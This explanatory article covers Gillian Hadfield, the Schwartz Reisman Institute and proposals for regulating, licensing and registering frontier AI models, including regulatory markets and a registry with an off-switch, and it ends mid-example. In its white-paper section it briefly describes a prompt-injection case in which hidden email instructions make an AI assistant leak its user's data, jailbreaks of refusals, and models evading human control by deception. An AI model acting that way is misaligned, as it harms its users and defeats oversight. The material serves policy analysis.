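# Gillian Hadfield, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and proposals to regulate and register frontier AI models

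## The institute, Gillian Hadfield and their approach to AI governance

Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist who studies how societies make and enforce rules, and now works mainly on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2023 Hadfield co-authored two proposals for governing the most capable AI models: "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper by 24 authors, and a short essay with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly that called for a national registry of large models. Hadfield was then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), a research centre at the University of Toronto, but wrote in a personal capacity.

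### The institute and its first director

SRI began with a $100 million donation to the University of Toronto from Gerald Schwartz, founder of the private equity firm Onex, and Heather Reisman, founder of the bookseller Indigo. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman*, the couple made the gift in 2019, and it also helped build the campus that now houses the institute. The institute's strategic plan for 2021–2024 set the goal of research and practical solutions that help AI and other advanced technologies benefit all of humanity. The institute is more a network than a department, and its *Our Community* page lists over 180 researchers from 20 disciplines, including computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and historians.

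Hadfield directed SRI from 2019 to 2023 and held the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society from 2019 to 2024. Hadfield was also a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2023. This role is relevant to the 2023 proposals because both would have regulated OpenAI, among other companies. Hadfield is now a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, a part-time visiting researcher at Google, and a senior adviser to Fathom, an organisation that promotes one version of Hadfield's ideas.

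Kelly Lyons, an information scientist, became interim director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) on 1 January 2024, the institute announced. David Lie, a computer security researcher, began a four-year term as director on 1 July 2024. According to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI*, the university also replaced Hadfield's single chair with two, which it gave to Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who both work on AI safety.

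Hadfield remains a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI), which is a loose tie. Under the terms in SRI's *Get Involved*, affiliates join seminars and research exchanges but have no duty to speak for the institute. SRI publicises their work, and they can expect renewal as long as they take part.

### Some terms, and the debate of 2023

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Registration is a duty to tell a government agency about a model and disclose set facts about it, much as car owners register their vehicles. It doesn't require the model to meet a safety standard. Licensing is a duty to get the government's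 permission before developing or deploying a model, much as doctors need a licence to practise. The government grants permission only to those who meet set standards.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI regulation dealt with particular uses. The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 followed the pattern of product safety law, which suited the AI of the time because a tool that sorts tumours or scores loan applicants has a known purpose and a known user. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives three reasons why the new models fitted this approach badly. One model could serve an almost unlimited range of uses, nobody could explain how it worked or predict what a larger one would do, and private companies held most of the existing knowledge as trade secrets. Leading scientists also disagreed in public. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton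 warned of a threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, thought the fear ridiculous. Governments had little independent evidence to help them decide who was right. The EU rewrote its draft to cover generative AI, and by the end of 2023 Britain had held a summit on AI safety and the United States had issued an executive order.

### Writing a rule and building the means to apply it

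Most of this debate was about what the rules should be, such as which uses to forbid and which risks to limit. Hadfield's criticism, which dates back to a 2012 article, is that such debates take legal infrastructure for granted. Hadfield uses this term for the rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and put them into effect.

A legislature can quickly write a rule such as "no discriminatory hiring tools", and American employment law already forbids much of what it covers. But a software company cannot tell from the rule which test to run. Statisticians have many measures of bias, and a tool that passes one may necessarily fail another. Somebody has to choose the measure, obtain the data, hear complaints and impose penalties. In ordinary employment cases, regulators, judges and juries do this work, drawing on decades of case law. Hadfield points out that governments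 have still not told developers of AI hiring tools, in technical terms, what they must do to avoid liability.

The registry proposed in 2023 is one piece of infrastructure in this sense. Hadfield has since proposed a similar registry for AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user with little supervision. If an agent orders goods and the payment never comes, the supplier needs somebody to sue. Company law solved this problem by requiring every business to file a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants a similar public record for agents.

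### Two deficits

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is the regulatory market, which she developed with Jack Clark. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) first applied the idea to AI. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield also listed an OpenAI affiliation. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, another developer that the scheme would regulate. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) reworked the proposal in April 2023, three months before the registry essay, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the final version in 2026.

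In that final version Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that existing approaches suffer from a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is governments' inability to turn a demand such as "AI must be safe" into requirements that engineers can follow, and to keep those requirements current. Hiring more experts would not fully fix this, because much of the science is missing. For example, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, has no settled method comparable to those drug companies use to run clinical trials and interpret the statistics.

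Governments have mostly responded by leaving the detail to industry. This creates the democratic deficit, because private bodies that are not accountable to voters end up making choices about values. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI with steamboats. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. There is no such agreement on what makes a hiring decision fair. Yet the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to adopt its own policy and objectives, such as fairness, and document how it pursues them. The public must pay to read such standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them.

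China doesn't fit the first half of this diagnosis well. A 2024 Chinese standard requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Their models must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions they should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those they should answer. So a state can write detailed rules for these models quickly, though Hadfield and Clark say the effect on quality and cost is unknown. They also note that the Communist Party has a presence inside Chinese companies, which gives the state insight into the technology that Western governments lack.

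### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the goals and private regulators to work out how to meet them. Their most detailed example is the risk that somebody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon.

1. The government sets an outcome. In Hadfield's version, a model must not raise the risk that a non-state actor develops a bioweapon above the risk that already exists from methods and tools without AI.
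2. The government licenses several private regulators, in this case red-teaming firms. A panel of experts judges whether each firm's methods justify "high confidence" that a model gives attackers no significant help. The panel decides what counts as high confidence, and revises its view as the science improves.
3. Every developer of a frontier model, including those that publish their models for anyone to download, must sign a paid contract with a licensed firm by a set date. Developers choose among the firms on cost and efficiency, and they can switch.
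4. The chosen firm designs the tests, runs them and tells the developer what to fix. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. A developer without a regulator faces penalties.
5. The government audits the firms. If a firm's methods fail to deliver the outcome, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The licence here belongs to the regulator. The developer needs a contract, and no official approves the model itself.

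Parts of this approach already exist. Developers hire outside groups to red-team their models, though no government licenses the testers. American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, a private body that writes rules and fines its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitor, and Hadfield and Clark care most about competition, because they expect it to draw money and engineers into testing and controlling AI. They cite a 2024 Georgetown University estimate that only two percent of AI research concerned safety. They think public agencies will not invent the missing tools, and that companies that invent them in-house will aim them at corporate goals.

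They also hope that several countries could license the same regulatory firm, each setting its own outcomes for the firm to meet, so that a developer could enter all of those markets through one regulator. The countries would not first have to agree on common rules, which Hadfield and Clark think the United States and China are unlikely to do.

### The risk of lenient regulators

A private regulator would depend on fees from the companies it regulates. It could win customers by being efficient or by being easy to satisfy, and if one regulator relaxes its tests, the others may feel they have to follow. Over time a regulator might come to share its clients' point of view, or simply help them cheat, which economists call capture.

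Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators could be captured by the companies they oversee. Their main safeguard is the licence. A lenient private regulator may gain customers for a while, but it would lose all of them if the government revoked its licence. Rival regulators also have a reason to report cheating, and the government might need to watch only five or ten regulators in a field with 1,000 AI companies. Public agencies are already open to capture through lobbying, campaign money and officials who move to and from industry. Hadfield therefore argues that capture is probably no more likely under the scheme than under public regulators, and may well be less likely.

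Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulatory market depends on a government willing to act and cannot create that political will. They cite two cases as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work.

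Auditing by outcome is also especially difficult for frontier models. It works well where failures are frequent enough to count, as with accidents involving self-driving cars, but nobody can count bioweapons attacks that did not happen. The expert panel would therefore have to judge the firms' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise whose absence is the technical deficit. Hadfield holds that overseeing regulators requires different, or perhaps less, technical capacity than regulating developers. This seems plausible for self-driving cars but less plausible for bioweapons risks.

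The other difficulty is the small number of developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that a field with only two or three developers can hardly support several competing regulators, and few companies build frontier models. If the market can sustain only one or two red-teaming firms, revoking a firm's licence would leave developers without an alternative, so the threat of revocation, on which the scheme depends, would lose much of its force.

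American versions of the idea have made it voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. He includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Legislators have taken up related schemes. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* page identifies California's bill SB 813 with the proposal. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, describe an Ohio bill under which a developer that submits to a licensed verifier would gain a presumption in court that it took reasonable care, which the other side could rebut. An opt-in scheme is easier to pass, but a developer that dislikes strict testing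 can stay out and face lawsuits without the added protection.

### What SRI did with the idea

Regulatory markets are also the part of this programme that SRI itself took up. It published a summary of Clark and Hadfield's paper, and on 15 April 2024 it brought together 33 experts from across North America to work out how governments might put the scheme into practice. Hadfield, who was no longer director but still held the chair, presented the idea. She later wrote in *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (The Hill Times, 2025) that the participants came from government, large technology companies, firms that test AI, civil society and universities.

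SRI published the resulting report in 2025, with Hadfield among its authors. Jamie Sandhu, a co-author and policy researcher at SRI, summarises it in the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* The report finds three gaps. Governments lack clear goals for safe AI, enough technical expertise, and processes quick enough to oversee private regulators. The market lacks licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance. The scheme is also untested in real conditions, so the report recommends pilot projects to test and refine the licensing and evaluation tools.

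Sandhu cites TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, as a sign of progress. TELUS worked with the firm Armilla AI on an outside evaluation, in two languages, of the performance, robustness, bias and fairness of its AI customer service tool. This is evidence that companies will use independent testers, but it is little evidence about the harder half of the scheme, in which a government sets the outcome and can put a bad tester out of business. One evaluation of a customer service tool does not justify Sandhu's claim that the question is no longer whether the model can work but how to make it work.

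The Schwartz Reisman Institute has promoted regulatory markets under its own name, but the white paper, the registry essay and Hadfield's later testimony to Canada's Parliament were her own.

Under Lie, the institute has moved closer to technical AI safety. Grosse works on Anthropic's alignment team, and Duvenaud recently finished a long sabbatical there. Lie and Duvenaud both sit on the Canadian government's advisory group on safe and secure AI, according to the institute's *Who We Are*, and Hinton is the institute's strategic adviser. The institute also still works on governance. The news items listed with its *Geoffrey Hinton awarded Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* include a seminar by Duvenaud on tests for dangerous capabilities, meant to detect when models become too powerful to oversee, and the appointment of the security expert Bruce Schneier as a visiting policy fellow for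 2025–26.

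## The 2023 white paper on regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 white paper that Hadfield co-wrote, addresses which AI models need their own rules and what their developers should have to do, whereas regulatory markets are a way to make and enforce rules of any kind. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that governments develop safety standards for the most capable models, gather information about them during development, and enforce the standards, if necessary by requiring a licence. They revised the paper in November 2023.

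### The 24 authors

The paper's 24 authors came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and the law firm Akin Gump. At least nine had ties to an AI company: five to OpenAI, two to Google DeepMind, one to Microsoft and one to Cohere's research arm. The five with ties to OpenAI include Hadfield, who was still advising the company, and Yonadav Shavit, a Harvard researcher who did contract work for it. Six people led the project, among them Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI.

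Hadfield is in the second group of authors, 18 people listed alphabetically. The November version lists her affiliations as the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (an AI research institute in Toronto) and OpenAI, but not SRI. Noam Kolt, the other Toronto author, had earlier held a fellowship at SRI, and also advised Google DeepMind and helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI while studying for a doctorate at Toronto, according to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Noam Kolt* page.

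According to a note on the first page, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" and does not commit any author's employer. Contributions ranged from writing and research to detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft. Hadfield therefore made a substantive contribution and agreed to be named as an author. The paper does not show which passages were hers or whether she favoured licensing.

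### Why regulate the model and not only its uses

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. For instance, a model would qualify if it could carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, evade human control by deception, or let a non-expert make a new chemical or biological weapon. The word "could" matters because they want many of the precautions taken before anyone knows what the model can do. They did not think any model of 2023 was dangerous in this sense, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be.

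This makes the definition awkward to apply, since a regulator would have to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules covered it. The paper admits that the definition is too imprecise for a law, and discusses using a compute threshold instead, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can work out how much compute a model will need before training starts, and anyone who can afford that much can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so developers can build equally capable models with less compute each year, and a fixed threshold would miss more and more of them. Some of its authors would have preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any development that goes beyond existing capabilities.

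Their case for special rules rests on three problems.

**Unexpected capabilities.** A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. The paper cites modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and acknowledges that some researchers doubt these jumps are real. Skills also emerge after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do more than the same model alone.

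**Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, so that an AI email assistant follows them and sends the attacker its user's private data.

**Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights (the trained parameters) of its language model LLaMA. Within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA (training it further on a small set of examples) to imitate ChatGPT. Later research suggests that such imitations fall short of the original, which weakens this second example.

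Rules about how AI is used work by holding known organisations, such as hospitals and power companies, to account. They do little about a criminal who downloads a model, and a hospital regulator cannot guard against a capability that even the developer has not noticed. The danger can also begin before release, because a thief can steal the weights or a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. The white paper therefore proposes rules that apply during training, at release and afterwards.

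### Standards, visibility and compliance

The proposed regime has three building blocks, including safety standards and regulatory visibility. AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would help develop the standards, which could later become law. Regulatory visibility means what a regulator can know about the models companies are building and what those models can do. Governments could increase it by inviting companies to disclose information, requiring them to report it, auditing them, or protecting whistleblowers. The abstract also mentions registration, but the discussion of visibility does not describe how a register would work.

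The paper sets out increasingly strict options for securing compliance. The least strict is for companies to regulate themselves and obtain voluntary certificates, which the authors expect to be too weak on its own. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that could investigate companies, publicise violations, impose fines and, in the worst cases, shut a company out of the market. Licensing is the strictest option because it applies in advance, while the authority would use these powers only after a violation.

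Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warn that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers disproportionately to the risk. A deployment licence would resemble the approval a drug needs before sale. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cite as precedents the special certificates for experimental aircraft and American controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They also want governments to invest first in tests and expert staff, because companies can easily capture a regulator that knows less than they do.

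Whichever method of enforcement a government chose, developers would start with four standards:

1. Assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and for how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.
2. Let outside experts examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
3. Decide whether and how to release the model by a fixed procedure based on the assessed risk.
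4. Keep watching after release, for example by repeating a light assessment every three months, and tighten the restrictions if the risk has grown.

The third standard sorts models into four tiers.

| Assessed risk | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Releases the model with no extra restrictions | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
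| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Monitors closely and keeps the weights from high-risk parties; after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model can move to the tier above | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Adds strong safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and limiting fine-tuning | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them |
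| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Withholds the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

### The case against licensing

GovAI held a public discussion of the paper in the summer of 2023. According to GovAI's *Webinar* page, Anderljung and O'Keefe presented the paper, and two outsiders responded: Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the AI institute fast.ai.

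Howard had already published a long attack on the proposals, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It began as a red-team review of the white paper. Anderljung and Leung gave Howard drafts, and Shavit helped him sharpen the criticism.

Howard's main argument starts from the claim that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. If regulators insist on safety, developers can comply only by keeping the weights secret and selling access through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. A few companies and anyone who stole the full model would then have it, while everyone else, including governments, would get a limited version. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers predict, Howard thinks this imbalance would be more dangerous than the misuse the rules are meant to prevent. He would instead regulate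 high-risk uses, protect sensitive infrastructure such as DNA printers, and let many people study open models and build defences with them.

The dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, follows from this. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, and their lowest tier would permit it. For potentially dangerous models they advise waiting until release is safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. The comparison is weak because a software flaw is usually patched fairly soon, which ends the secrecy. An equivalent fix for an open model may never arrive, since, as Howard points out, anyone can fine-tune it for any purpose. For the most dangerous models, waiting could amount to a permanent ban on open release, and the white paper would have been clearer if it had said so.

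That doesn't make the ban wrong. Howard reasons that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But he also argues that weights are easy to steal and copy, which is a good reason to require security before release. The disagreement continued in 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right if such models can cause catastrophes that defences cannot contain. Howard expects broad access to strengthen the defenders. The white paper lists the balance between attack and defence among its uncertainties.

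The white paper responds only briefly to concerns about concentration of power. It concedes that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that industry could capture the regulator. It suggests action against abuses of market dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and institutional limits on private influence. These measures address competition between companies, but hardly touch Howard's concern about what a company might do with an unrestricted model that nobody else has. In arguing for a development licence, the white paper notes that a company might use a powerful model only in-house. But the conditions it suggests for that licence, such as protection against theft and risk assessments before training, would not limit what the company did with the model afterwards. The computer scientists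 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that keeping powerful models from spreading would benefit only the companies that already have them.

Howard also objects that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. The timing encouraged suspicion, because in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The white paper is more cautious than Altman was, since it treats licensing as a last resort and would exempt the models then on sale. Its authors disclose their affiliations and warn about capture in general, but they don't address the question of their own interests.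 The better defence is that readers can check the argument, and that the heaviest duties would fall on the companies that employed some of the authors.

The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is easier to answer. Anderljung and colleagues say that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier rules would only complement that work. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice also called the choice between present and future harms a false one, and backed a federal licensing plan like the one from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. But legislators have limited time, and the white paper gives no guidance on what they should address first.

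Later critics focused on whether licensing would work. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the regulated product is hard to define and many of the risks are too poorly understood to be given probabilities. This is a serious problem for the deployment licence, whose value depends on tests that the white paper concedes were in their infancy. It is also unclear how an American court would treat a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 analysis, finds that free-speech law may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation.

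*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations rather than regulating particular models or uses. This would avoid having to decide, model by model, which might be dangerous. The 2023 white paper mentions licensing the organisation as an option, but only in a footnote.

### What happened to the predictions

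The prediction about dangerous capabilities has held up well. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* page. The white paper had listed powerful hacking three years earlier, and its top risk tier prescribes withholding the model, but Anthropic made the decision itself. David Lie, SRI's director, and Bruce Schneier responded with an op-ed on who should decide when a model is too dangerous.

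The case is weaker evidence that such capabilities arrive unnoticed, since Anthropic found this one before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that risks can emerge in leaps, and gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. That example shows how fast people can adopt a tool, but it isn't evidence that a model suddenly acquired a skill its developer had failed to predict.

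Proliferation has also been fast. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model comparable to one of OpenAI's closed models. This required no theft, because DeepSeek chose to give its model away. American companies pulled ahead again within months, and a DeepSeek update then closed much of the gap.

Rapid proliferation also makes licensing less effective, because licensing works best when a few companies train dangerous models on huge, easily traced clusters of computers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes five trends away from that situation: smaller models, hidden models, models that gain abilities from added tools, decentralised computing and open release. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating uses and defending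 against attacks, which is close to what Howard recommended. So far, the most capable models still come from a small number of large developers, which a regulator can find, but similar capabilities reach everyone else some months later. Licensing could therefore provide time to prepare defences, but could not keep a capability out of circulation for long.

### From visibility to reporting and registration

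The visibility proposals attracted less opposition than licensing. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a workable rule involves value judgements and may sometimes be technically impossible. But it supports incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without drastically more staff and expertise.

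Hadfield co-wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what developers should report and to whom. Four of its ten authors had worked on the white paper. It lists Hadfield under the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, again without SRI.

Under their scheme, developers would give commercially sensitive details only to the government, including a model's design, training data and compute, and the company's upcoming training runs. They would report safety test results, accidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and their safeguards to the government, independent experts and other developers. In biosecurity, for example, only the government would see which biological data a developer had used, but all three groups would learn whether the model helped people make pathogens more than existing methods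 do. A developer would receive its competitors' safety reports only if it filed its own.

The scheme could begin voluntarily, perhaps with companies paying a deposit that they recover by reporting in good faith. However, a company that reported would be handing over evidence against itself. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage thorough testing. If reporting became law, they propose protecting companies from liability arising from their reports and punishing false reports. For the voluntary version, they suggest removing the developer's name from damaging reports that competitors and experts see. They admit that readers might guess the name from the tests, which is probable because there are so few frontier developers.

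Hadfield also co-wrote a broader paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called for much stronger oversight of advanced AI. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Three of its 25 authors, Hadfield, Tegan Maharaj and Sheila McIlraith, list SRI among their affiliations, though this does not make the article a statement by the institute.

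Bengio and colleagues treat registration as an immediate need. They say regulators should require developers to register key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout the systems' life cycle, along with incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring of supercomputer use. They also say governments "must be prepared" to require licenses for developing exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, and should build the capacity to do so now.

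The article also exposes a weakness in the white paper's risk tiers. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after a later enhancement. Twelve months without signs of danger would therefore be weak evidence that a model is free of severe risk. Bengio and colleagues would instead make developers prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers must. They give less detail on registration, and do not say which agency would keep the register or what would happen to a developer that failed to register.

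## The proposal for a national registry of large AI models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) named US agencies that could keep a register of frontier models and proposed a way to enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the essay on 12 July 2023. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then Carnegie's president. Tim O'Reilly runs the technology publisher O'Reilly Media.

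### The essay of July 2023

The essay starts from how little governments knew about models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Even AI companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted each country to keep a register of large generative models. A model's size and capabilities would determine whether it had to be registered, with the threshold set slightly above GPT-4. Its developer would have to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the register in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model itself or the data files. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers would face substantial penalties and, at a minimum, lose its registration.

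Under the proposal, nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban would apply to companies, individuals and government bodies that buy access, so customers would have to check that a model is registered. A developer that lost its registration or never had one would therefore lose sales, even without an inspection.

In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first. The essay suggests that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might let the government begin without new legislation. It doesn't name a law that would support the ban on using unregistered models, and that ban is probably the hardest part of the proposal to base on existing powers.

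### Why registration came first, and in confidence

Licensing requires a standard to judge models against, and in 2023 nobody could say with confidence what large AI models could do. Many of the worst uses were already illegal, and a registry would help officials enforce the laws against them, including export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. It would also give the government staff who understood the technology. Licensing could follow where needed, for example for models that help run a power grid.

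Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since anyone who avoids such a light duty deserves a closer look. But a register lists only the developers who complied, so someone has to notice who is missing. Customers can do this by asking for proof of registration, but only if the developer sells its model.

The EU's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. The essay instead proposes disclosure only to governments, to protect developers' trade secrets and avoid discouraging innovation. This is somewhat at odds with its argument that it is not democratically legitimate for only companies to know what they are building, because a confidential register would inform officials but tell the public little more than before.

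### The detailed design of 2024

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the essay into a working design. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the report. It gives example thresholds, chosen to leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and catch the next generation. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of them:

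- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one);
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those the model uses on a typical input;
- at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, if the developer trained the model mainly on data about a high-risk field or somebody has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cybersecurity, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

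The compute figure in the last test is a thousandth of the general one, so it would reach fairly small specialist models.

An entry would identify the developer and state whether the model's weights, data or code are public. It would give the number of parameters and the training compute to within 10 percent, and the amount of training data to within 5 percent. The developer would also list the types of data, such as text or genetic sequences, and outline the model's architecture, computing capacity, security, main uses and monitoring after release. It would have to share the results of any safety tests it had run, but no particular test would be required.

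McKernon and colleagues left out the location of data centres because that information could help saboteurs. They also decided against initially requiring developers to disclose the sources of their training data. Developers would resist because the sources are commercially valuable and naming them can invite lawsuits. The report's summary still lists "provenance" among the fields, which contradicts its detailed recommendation.

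Developers would register a model before its public release, because the figures are more reliable by then and many experimental models are never released. But a company could use a powerful model internally for months without registering it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for instance if somebody steals it, and in the long term they want governments to learn about models earlier.

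After that, developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The report rejects the quarterly updates that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 as a constant administrative burden. Minor variants could share an entry with a "family" of similar models. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's best by, for example, 20 percent in size, compute or data. Every member of a family would have to meet the same security requirements and have the same open or closed status, to discourage developers from putting all their models in one family.

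A developer that failed to comply could be fined a share of its annual turnover, which would matter to a large company as well as a small one. The report proposes no percentage, but cites the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent. Buyers who failed to check whether a model was registered would also face fines. They could look this up on a public page, while the rest of the model's entry stayed confidential.

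### The 2026 restatement

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield explains that the GPT-4 threshold marked the limit of the government's knowledge, not an estimate of where danger began, and that it would move over time. She calls this kind of knowledge "legibility," a term from the political scientist James Scott. Early states mapped land and imposed surnames so that they could identify the people and property they wanted to tax.

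Hadfield also puts more emphasis on requiring buyers to check that a model is registered, which she compares to an employer's duty to verify that a new worker may work in the country. If every commercial buyer had to confirm a model's registration continuously, perhaps by software at each request, the government could quickly halt the model's use by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an off-switch.

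The three versions differ in several ways:

| | Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023 | McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Hadfield, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Near and slightly above GPT-4 in size and capabilities | Any one of four example tests | A moving line at the edge of what the government knows |
| Training data | A description | Amount and types | Amount, nature and sources |
| Who must check | Every buyer, including individuals | All third-party users, though enforcement would focus on businesses | Commercial buyers |
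| Main sanction | De-registration for poor or deceptive disclosure | Lost sales, backed by fines | Penalties for poor disclosure, and suspension for serious risk |

The change in the last row matters most. Under the 2023 version a developer could lose its registration for inadequate disclosure, whereas under the 2026 version even an honest developer could lose it because the model is dangerous. Somebody therefore has to decide how much danger is too much, which a licensing standard would also settle. McKernon and colleagues themselves describe the power to remove a product that fails its requirements as a feature of licensing. Registration would still be less demanding at the start, because a developer could release a model without first proving that it was safe.

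### How the off-switch would work

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to sell access to it. The developer files an entry, and the registry gives the model a public identifier. A hospital that wants the model to summarise patient records uses the identifier to confirm that the model is registered, then signs a contract. The hospital's software then checks the registration each time it sends a request.

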